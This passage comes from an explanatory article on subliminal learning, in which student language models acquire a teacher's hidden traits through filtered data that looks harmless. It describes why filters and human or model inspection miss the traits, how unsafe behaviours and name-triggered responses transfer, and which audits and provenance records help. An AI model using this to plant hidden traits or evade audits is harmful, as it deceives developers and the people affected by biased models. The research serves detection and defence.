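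Using a different base model for the student was a less reliable protection under another common form of distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. All the students in the main comparison picked up some of the preference, and those that shared the teacher's base model did not consistently pick up more. Filtering the text is also less useful here, because the teacher can give "bear" a high probability at a point where the student wrote something else. When the researchers left animal names out when comparing the two models' probabilities, transfer fell sharply.

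### What inspecting the data can find

Cloud and colleagues tried several ways to find the trait in the filtered data. They asked language models to classify the data, showed models examples from it in a prompt, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

In a related experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher model answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes any answer that refers to its preference. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and language models could often identify. Some apparent cases of hidden transfer may therefore result from imperfect filtering.

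Even the numbers may contain a pattern that simple counting can find. Tang and colleagues measured how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The random lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in three small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier studies of larger models, so their order probably matters more in those models.

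An auditor can use such patterns if there is something to compare them with. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) gave a biased teacher and its base model the same prompts and applied the same filter to both. A classifier that only counted words perfectly separated the two sets of text. But the teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long, compared with 65 for the base model's, so the classifier could succeed without detecting anything about the unsafe behaviour. Its success shows only that the sources differ, as with classifiers that recognise which dataset an image came from.

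### Records of origin and tests of the student

Since the data may look normal, it helps to know where it came from. According to Live Science, Cloud and colleagues write in their *Nature* paper that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data as well as behaviour. A useful record would name the model that wrote each dataset, its base model, any instructions it was given, and how the data was filtered. A developer who discovered a fault in the teacher model could then find every student model at risk. Most datasheets could easily include this information.

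Such records are practical for data that a company generates with its own models. They are much harder to keep for text from the web, where nobody may know which pages a model wrote. Filtering can't fully make up for missing records. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that datasets often contain trillions of tokens and that even very accurate filters make mistakes.

A developer who knows the teacher's base model can choose a different one for the student. This is probably the simplest precaution, though Tang and colleagues' results show that it reduces the risk without removing it. It also means using a weaker teacher or student if the best available ones belong to the same family.

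The remaining safeguard is to test the student, and the experiments suggest several ways in which a test could miss something:

- **The question may be too direct.** Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.
- **The preference may not show in the answers yet.** In one training run described in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier account of the same work, the student almost never said "cat" for the first thousand steps, while the probability it gave to the word rose steadily.
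- **The system prompt may be wrong.** As in the hiring tests, a model can look neutral under one prompt and not under another.
- **The tester may check only the teacher's known trait.** *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own.

Feng and colleagues point out that the same dataset can also have a strong effect under one training method and little under another. So a supplier who trains a small student model on the data and finds nothing wrong hasn't shown that a customer's student will be safe. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a given training process will pass on.

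### How far this applies to social bias

A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a tendency to treat people differently by race or sex. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method, in which a teacher model is instructed to have the trait, clearly passed on a simple preference in only one of four models. It did not pass on the more complex opinion that AI is superior to humans.

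A student model can pick up more complex behaviour under favourable conditions. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained on the teachers' number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names, and never for prompts with men's names or no name. Replying in French does little harm, but matched-input tests for sex discrimination are designed to detect this kind of difference in how a model responds to a woman's name.

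These students had an easier task than most because they were trained on the teacher's probabilities and on the half of the lists most typical of the teacher. A student trained only on the numbers needed millions of lists. Its rate of French replies to women's names reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) likewise found that a teacher's broad tendencies can pass to a student through this kind of training, while behaviour that appears only in response to a rare cue mostly doesn't.

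Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that stereotypes about race, gender, religion and class can also reach a student through filtered text that looks harmless. In all of these experiments, however, researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait and usually made it strong. The biases that audits find in ordinary models are often weaker, such as a gap of a few percentage points between applicants with different names, and may not leave a strong enough pattern in unrelated text to affect a student. A teacher's stereotypes are probably more likely to spread through text that openly expresses them but gets past a filter.

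Researchers could test this with one of the models that favour women's names in hiring. They would have that model and a version edited to remove the preference each write text unrelated to people or jobs. They would then train two students from the same base model, one on each set of text. If only the student trained on the unedited model's text treated matched résumés differently, the preference must have come through that text.
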